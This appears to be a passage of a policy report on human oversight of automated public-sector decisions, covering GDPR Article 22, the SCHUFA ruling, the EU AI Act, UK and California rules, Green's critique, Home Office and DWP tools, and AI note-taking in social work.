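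Officials who had promised savings had a reason not to run such a test, so the decision to run it is better left to an auditor or another body that is not responsible for delivering those savings. The Royal Commission proposed a national body to monitor and audit automated decisions, but that body still did not exist when the anti-corruption commission turned down the referrals in 2024.

Two notorious cases are a poor guide to how often staff objections fail, because a commission of inquiry is unlikely to examine a department that corrects a formula after an officer's email. The conditions above explain why these objections failed, and the contrast with the successful appeals supports that explanation. But researchers would need to study objections that organisations accepted to show which condition matters most.

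Australia has meanwhile introduced the Integrated Assessment Tool, which determines how much home care an older person gets. The Centre for Public Integrity, a research group, says that the tool often underestimates people's needs and that assessors are not allowed to correct a wrong result, according to Tin Tức's *Lo ngại rủi ro khi AI tham gia quyết định hành chính*. In September 2026 Kate Chaney, a member of parliament, introduced a bill that would require agencies to tell people when an automated system had made a decision about them, explain the decision and let them ask for a review. As reported, the bill would give those rights to the older person, who would have to recognise and challenge a mistake that an assessor had already seen but been unable to correct.

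## What law and professional codes ask of the deciding worker

Kate Chaney's bill in Australia would let people challenge an automated decision after an agency has made it. Most rules on the subject apply earlier and require a person to take part in the decision. In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Green (2022) examined 41 such laws, proposals and guidance documents from around the world. Twenty of them restrict decisions that are "solely" automated, 14 stress that staff keep their discretion, and seven require human involvement to be "meaningful" without defining the word precisely.

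### Europe's rule on automated decisions

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly serious effects on them. The article makes exceptions for contracts, explicit consent and decisions that a statute authorises. When an organisation relies on a contract or consent, the person can still demand that a human review the case.

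The article does not describe what that human has to do. In guidance from 2018, European data regulators interpreted it as requiring a worker who has the authority and competence to change the result and who considers all the relevant information. Under that interpretation, an agency does not satisfy the article by having someone simply click "confirm".

In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. The case involved SCHUFA, a German credit agency that calculates how likely people are to repay a loan. A woman whose bank had refused her a loan wanted to know how SCHUFA had arrived at her score. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied a number and the bank decided. Under that reading, the agency that understood the calculation would escape the rule on automated decisions, and the bank could not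 explain a calculation it had never seen.

After this judgment, an organisation cannot rely on a worker's signature to show that a person made the decision if she almost always follows the score. She counts as the decision-maker only if she can reach a different answer and the score does not settle the matter in practice. The court did not say how often she must disagree. The rate of disagreement would be a poor test, because Polish employment advisers changed very few profiles, but some had already influenced the result through the answers they ticked.

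### Competence and authority in the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act of 2024 is more specific. It regulates "high-risk" systems, which include many of those that assess benefit claims, job applicants and asylum cases. Under Article 14, the company that builds such a system must design it so that the person overseeing it can:

- understand its abilities and limits, and notice when it is malfunctioning
- remain aware of automation bias
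- interpret its output correctly
- ignore or reverse the output, or decide not to use the system in a particular case
- stop the system safely

Article 26 requires the organisation that uses the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them.

An agency can grant authority by memo, but the other abilities are harder to supply. Knowing about automation bias does not protect a worker from it, and Green cites research in which the bias persisted after training and explicit instructions to check the machine. Neither article mentions time, although an adviser with four minutes for an interview could argue that "support" should include it. Workers can also have formal authority that is risky for them to use, as naviHealth's coordinators did under their length-of-stay target.

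These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but an amending law that took effect in July postponed them, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). They will now apply from 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act, such as welfare and policing, and from 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that other safety laws already regulate. Until then, European caseworkers have to rely mainly on the GDPR and national law.

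### Meaningful involvement in the UK

The UK kept the GDPR when it left the EU, but has since loosened the rule on automated decisions. Under the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in it. *UK data reform becomes reality* (2026), by the law firm Lewis Silkin, explains that since 5 February 2026 organisations have generally been free to make such decisions if they provide safeguards, though stricter limits remain for special category data, such as information about health or ethnicity. The organisation must tell the person about the decision and let them comment on it, contest it and have a human intervene.

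The worker who intervenes must therefore be able to reopen the case and change the outcome. The Act is vaguer about a worker who takes part from the start. Anyone judging whether her part was meaningful has to consider how far the decision relied on profiling, but the Act has no list of abilities like the one in the EU AI Act. Ministers can define by regulation what counts as meaningful in particular kinds of case. They could require workers to read the file, or accept a quick glance as enough.

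An agency also has a reason to exaggerate how much its staff contribute to a decision. If staff are meaningfully involved, the decision isn't solely automated and the agency doesn't owe the person these particular safeguards. Someone whose case got a hurried check could then have less protection than someone whose case was decided by a computer alone.

### California's rule on medical necessity

California's Senate Bill 1120, in force since January 2025, allows health insurers to use software when they review requests for care. But only a licensed physician, or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issue, may deny, delay or change care on the ground that it is not medically necessary. That clinician must consider the treating clinician's recommendation and the patient's medical history and individual circumstances.

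The clinician therefore needs the ability to assess the patient from the records as well as permission to disagree with a prediction. Outsiders cannot easily tell whether she made that assessment. When a naviHealth doctor cited nH Predict's estimate in Frances Walter's case, nobody reading the file could know what the doctor would have concluded without it. California's law would probably not have helped Walter even if she had lived there, because federal law overrides most state regulation of private Medicare plans.

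### Can workers do what the rules require?

Green thinks that rules like these rest on the untested assumption that people can oversee algorithms. He concluded from the research available to him that people are bad at judging whether an algorithm's output is right and that their overrides usually make decisions worse. Explanations did not help and sometimes led people to trust a wrong answer more. London police who checked matches from a live facial recognition system judged them correct three times as often as they were.

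He sees this as a problem with the job itself. Agencies often adopt a tool because it predicts better than their staff, then ask the same staff to check its predictions. Checking a prediction is harder than making one, so training can solve only part of the problem.

Green also argues that a duty of oversight can make a bad tool look acceptable. In *State v. Loomis*, Wisconsin's Supreme Court let judges consider a commercial risk score called COMPAS when sentencing. The court worried about errors and bias in the score, and relied on judges' discretion to deal with them. It upheld Loomis's sentence because the trial court would have imposed the same one without the score. Green finds this reasoning circular, because a score that may not change any sentence is pointless, and the court needs to know that a score is good enough if it does change sentences.

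When a tool fails, managers can blame the worker closest to it. After Detroit police arrested a man because of a false facial recognition match, the police chief blamed "sloppy" investigation. The chief also admitted that the system was wrong 96 per cent of the time. The detective could have done better, but the chief's department chose to use the system.

### Green's alternative

Green opposes letting algorithms decide alone and proposes "institutional oversight", in which an agency has to justify a tool in a written report before using it. The report would first have to show that the use is acceptable at all, since he would ban some uses, such as facial recognition by the police, however accurate the software.

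For the remaining uses, the agency would consider how much discretion the decision needs and how trustworthy the tool is. A trustworthy tool could make most of the decisions that need little discretion. People should decide alone when a decision needs a lot of discretion and the tool is poor. They would also decide alone in the mixed cases, unless tests showed that the tool improved their decisions. Developers would run these tests in a laboratory, first with laypeople and then with practitioners, and the agency would keep monitoring overrides after launch.

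The public or an elected body would then have to approve the report. Green's model for cities is a 2018 ordinance in Cambridge, Massachusetts, that requires departments to get the city council's approval before using surveillance technology. For state and federal agencies, he suggests the American procedure of publishing a proposed rule and answering public comments.

### What newer evidence adds

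The best reply to Green is that an overseer who has information the tool lacks does not have to be a better forecaster than the tool. In many of the experiments he relied on, including his own, laypeople judged from a short profile containing much the same facts as the algorithm had, so they had no such advantage.

Green acknowledged one field study, of Allegheny County's faulty scores, that found the opposite. The trial in the larger Colorado county has since added to that evidence. The teams in that trial had heard the new allegation, which their tool could not use.

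Other new evidence supports Green. Most of the bail judges in the mid-Atlantic study, who had little more than a printed report to go on, did worse than their tool. Green also suggested a promising remedy, which was to have people make a preliminary decision before they see the tool's answer. Douglas County did this, and its teams mostly looked for reasons why an unwelcome score was wrong. Green's claim that people cannot oversee algorithms is still too broad, but lawmakers are also wrong to assume that anyone they assign to the job can do it.

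Green's argument that human oversight can make bad tools look acceptable has held up better. He points out that even perfect overseers would not make an unjust system just, and would make it harder to criticise. But a duty of human judgement can also open a tool to challenge. The SCHUFA ruling applied such a duty to a company that had left the final decision to a bank, and the lawsuit against UnitedHealth rests partly on the insurer's promise that clinicians would decide.

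Green is right to require agencies to prove that oversight works, but laboratory tests are a poor way to do it because they cannot show whether fewer children are injured or whether staff lose interest in the tool after a year. A small randomised rollout like Colorado's is more informative, and Green's rule that laboratory tests must succeed first could delay it. Approval by elected politicians is not a reliable safeguard either, since an elected government adopted Robodebt. The written report might have been more effective in that case, because income averaging would very probably have failed a published test on real pay records.

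### Reasons for rejecting a recommendation

A tool's design can weaken a worker's oversight without changing her formal powers. The UK Home Office uses software called Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases (IPIC) to recommend which immigration cases staff should deal with next and what action to consider. Staff accept or reject each recommendation.

Privacy International's *Automating the hostile environment* draws on internal documents the campaign group obtained after a year of freedom-of-information requests. It reports that officials had to explain rejecting a recommendation but not accepting one, and that they had longer to change a rejection than an acceptance.

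The report is probably correct for the version of the tool in those documents. The group had read the training material, and solicitors for people in the immigration system later described case records that fit its account. In a statement published by Privacy International, the solicitors said officials sometimes accepted recommendations "without any reasons given". The group and the solicitors are critics of the Home Office, but its published defence does not contradict them on this point.

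That defence appears in *Decision notice* (2024), a ruling by the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which regulates data protection and freedom of information. The Home Office said that it encouraged staff to reject unsuitable recommendations and set no targets for accepting or rejecting them. It also said that accepting a recommendation triggered no action until someone entered it in the main casework system, that the tool did not recommend whether to grant an application or bail, and that the department checked a random sample from its rules each year. The commissioner accepted this account, but he was ruling on whether the Home Office could withhold documents, not on whether its use of the tool was lawful.

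Even without targets, the form makes accepting a recommendation easier than rejecting it. An official might have 80 recommendations to clear in a day and doubt 16 of them. If each written reason takes four minutes, rejecting all 16 will add more than an hour to her work, while accepting them will add no time. Requiring reasons for rejections is still sensible, since designers can use them to find where the rules go wrong. The Home Office could ask for a short reason for both acceptances and rejections, or ask officials to justify a random sample of acceptances.

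Privacy International's *Complaint against the UK's automated recommendation tools in immigration operations* records that the group took the matter to the ICO as a data-protection complaint in August 2025. The complaint also covers a tool used in reviewing electronic tagging. No outcome appears to be public. A ruling could show whether pressing "accept" without giving a reason counts as meaningful involvement.

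### When the software limits the argument

*When Government Algorithms Quietly Become Rules* (Talbert, 2026) describes a different restriction on American disability examiners. At the first stage of a claim, they must use the Electronic Claims Analysis Tool (eCAT), which uses a series of screens and required fields to take them through the five steps that the regulations prescribe. It then produces a standard explanation of the decision, which becomes a main part of the record that judges see on appeal.

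The tool influences an examiner by setting the order in which she considers evidence and the lines of reasoning open to her at each step. It does not score the claimant or recommend an answer, so she has nothing to override. If the regulations permit an argument but the screens make it impractical to use, she is unlikely to put it in the explanation. The claimant's lawyer and the judge will then see a record without that argument and may assume the examiner did not find it persuasive.

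Talbert, a data scientist, makes a legal argument in an opinion piece, and his evidence about eCAT is limited. He documents one change, in version 9.0, which stopped examiners from "inadvertently" basing a decision on a rule about people who can still do heavy work. If they were using the rule by mistake, the change was a good one. He does not say how many claims it affected. He is concerned that the agency changed how a legal standard worked in every case by adjusting software, without the public notice that changing the regulation would have required.

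Immigration and Customs Enforcement removed "release" from the recommendations its risk assessment could make about detained immigrants, and one study estimated that releases fell by half as a result. An officer's freedom to disagree with a recommendation is a weaker check if the software can never recommend release.

Talbert would require agencies to disclose design features that steer reasoning. Agencies would also have to consult the public on major changes to a system if staff must use it for decisions about people's rights or benefits, it limits arguments that the law allows, and its output becomes the record for the courts. These requirements would address a problem that none of the oversight duties above covers well, which is that an examiner can be competent, well trained and free to decide either way, and still be unable to record her actual reason. Polish advisers had this problem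 with a form that had no box for homelessness.

### Choosing whose benefits to review

A worker can also have full control over a decision but no say in which cases reach her. Britain's Department for Work and Pensions is running a live test of a machine-learning model that helps select which claims to review for Universal Credit, the country's main working-age benefit, according to IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews*. The department says staff will always make the decision on a selected claim, and that these reviews have already saved £1.7 billion.

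That assurance covers what happens after selection. A caseworker can clear a claimant the model wrongly flagged, but only after the claimant has gone through the review. She also never sees the claims the model passed over, so she cannot notice if it keeps missing one kind of error or flagging one group of people. The Administrative Fairness Lab, a research group, says the department's earlier tools disproportionately flagged older, disabled and non-UK claimants.

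The group also says that only 21 per cent of reviews find a payment error. This figure describes the review programme, not the new model, and is hard to interpret without a comparison. A model that reached 21 per cent would be useful if reviews of randomly chosen claims found errors in 10 per cent of cases, but it would add nothing if those reviews also found errors in 21 per cent. The department could measure the random rate by mixing some randomly chosen claims into the caseload. It could also hide from caseworkers which claims the model had picked, so that they would not start a review expecting to find something wrong. Allegheny County similarly hides its risk score from investigators.

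Selection for a review may not affect a claimant seriously enough for the UK rules on automated decisions to apply. Under the SCHUFA judgment, an early step can count as a decision, but British courts do not have to follow that judgment because it came after the UK had left the EU.

### What social work and nursing bodies require

Professional codes apply to a worker's conduct whether or not a tool has made a "decision" in the legal sense. The table compares two regulators, which control who may practise, with two associations, which represent their members.

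| Body | What it expects | What it can do to a worker | What it offers one who refuses to use a tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social Work England (regulator) | Professional judgement, and accurate records that show how she reached a decision | Suspend her or remove her from the register | No protection from her employer |
| British Association of Social Workers | Under its 2025 guidance on generative AI, checking what the software produces | End her membership, but not her right to practise | Advice and representation |
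| Nursing and Midwifery Council (UK regulator) | Accurate records, and prompt action on risks to patients | Suspend her or strike her off | A ban on nurses victimising a colleague who raises a concern |
| American Nurses Association | Under its 2022 statement on AI, keeping her own judgement and remaining accountable for care | Nothing that affects her licence, which a state board controls | A published position she can cite |

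The professional associations have written about AI directly, but they cannot take away anyone's right to practise. The regulators can, but neither Social Work England's 2019 standards nor the nursing council's 2018 code mentions AI. A regulator would have to apply the general duties in these documents on records, judgement and safety, which are broad enough to cover the use of AI. For example, a nurse who ignored a sick patient because a screen was green would still be answerable under the code.

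Both UK regulators judge individual practitioners. They can discipline a social worker who signs a false record, but they have no similar power over the local council that bought the software and gave her ten minutes to check its output. The codes therefore have the same imbalance that Green criticized in the law. The nursing regulator has slightly more reach, because a manager who is also a nurse breaks the code if she punishes a colleague for speaking up.

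A worker who refuses to use a tool has to rely on employment law, which protects refusal poorly. British whistleblowing law protects someone who reports a danger or a breach of the law, but refusing to use a program does not count as a report. She would do better to put her reasons in writing first, as Colleen Taylor did. Texas gives nurses more protection, barring employers from punishing a nurse who refuses to do something that would violate her professional duties, if she explains why at the time. A general dislike of AI would still not be covered, because she would have to show how using the tool in that case would breach her duty to the patient.

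### Case notes written by software

Social workers in Britain are now testing these duties every day. Many councils give them software that records and transcribes conversations and drafts case notes. The Ada Lovelace Institute, which researches data and AI, found such tools in use at 85 local authorities, according to CARE (2026), a Christian advocacy charity. The institute's study, *Scribe and Prejudice?*, covered 17 councils in England and Scotland in 2025. It drew on 39 interviews with social workers and managers, according to CASCAIDr (2026), an organisation that advises on care law.

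*Social workers fully accountable for use of AI tools* (Information for Practice, 2026) notes that the tools saved social workers time on paperwork, and that some said they could build better relationships with the people they visited. Workers can look at the person they are visiting when they don't have to type.

CARE reports that some official records contained false warnings of suicidal thoughts. The next social worker to open such a file might treat the person as at risk, or doubt their fitness as a parent. If the council later trains a risk tool on its records, the invented warning becomes part of the training data.

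The institute found that social workers "assume full responsibility" for the AI note-taking tools they use. The Probation Institute's *Scribe and Prejudice* reproduces this finding because probation officers face similar questions. Professional Social Work Magazine's *Social workers at risk of legal action over AI inaccuracies* reports the institute's warning that social workers could face "professional or legal repercussions" for inaccurate notes. Many take on this responsibility with little training, and safeguards vary between councils.

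Social workers do not agree on what this responsibility involves. *Call for stronger governance of AI transcription in social work* (Eichler, 2026) reports wide variation in how accurate they thought the tools were and who they thought should oversee them. Workers who think a tool is accurate have little reason to read its drafts closely, so checking probably varies just as widely. The evidence comes from 39 interviews, which cannot show how much checking is typical or how often workers miss a false statement.

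Checking a summary carefully is difficult because the full transcript takes so long to read. An hour of conversation at 150 words a minute produces a transcript of 9,000 words, which takes 36 minutes to read at 250 words a minute. A 500-word summary takes two minutes. A social worker who remembers the visit should be able to catch a suicide warning that nobody uttered just by reading the summary. She is much less likely to notice that the software left out a child's remark about being afraid to go home, because nothing on the page will remind her of it. Reading the whole transcript would use up much of the time the tool was supposed to save.

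Unlike many of the workers in other cases, she has more information than the software, because she was in the room and it had only the sound. But her memory of the visit fades quickly, so a note she checks in the car afterward is safer than one she checks on Friday with seven others. A manager who approves the note without having been at the visit can judge only whether it is plausible.

The laws on automated decisions do little to help the person described in a note, because a note is a record rather than a decision. Data-protection law separately requires organisations to keep accurate records, and Social Work England requires its registrants to do the same. In practice, both duties depend on the worker who signs the note.

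In *Scribe and prejudice*, Parker (2026) writes that the tools could let social workers spend considerably more time with people but need regulation, testing and guidance. Councils have so far evaluated the tools mostly for efficiency. With consent, a council could keep the recordings of 100 visits and have a second social worker compare each with the signed note, counting false statements and important omissions. If errors were common even in notes that social workers had checked, the council would know that telling them to check more carefully was not enough.
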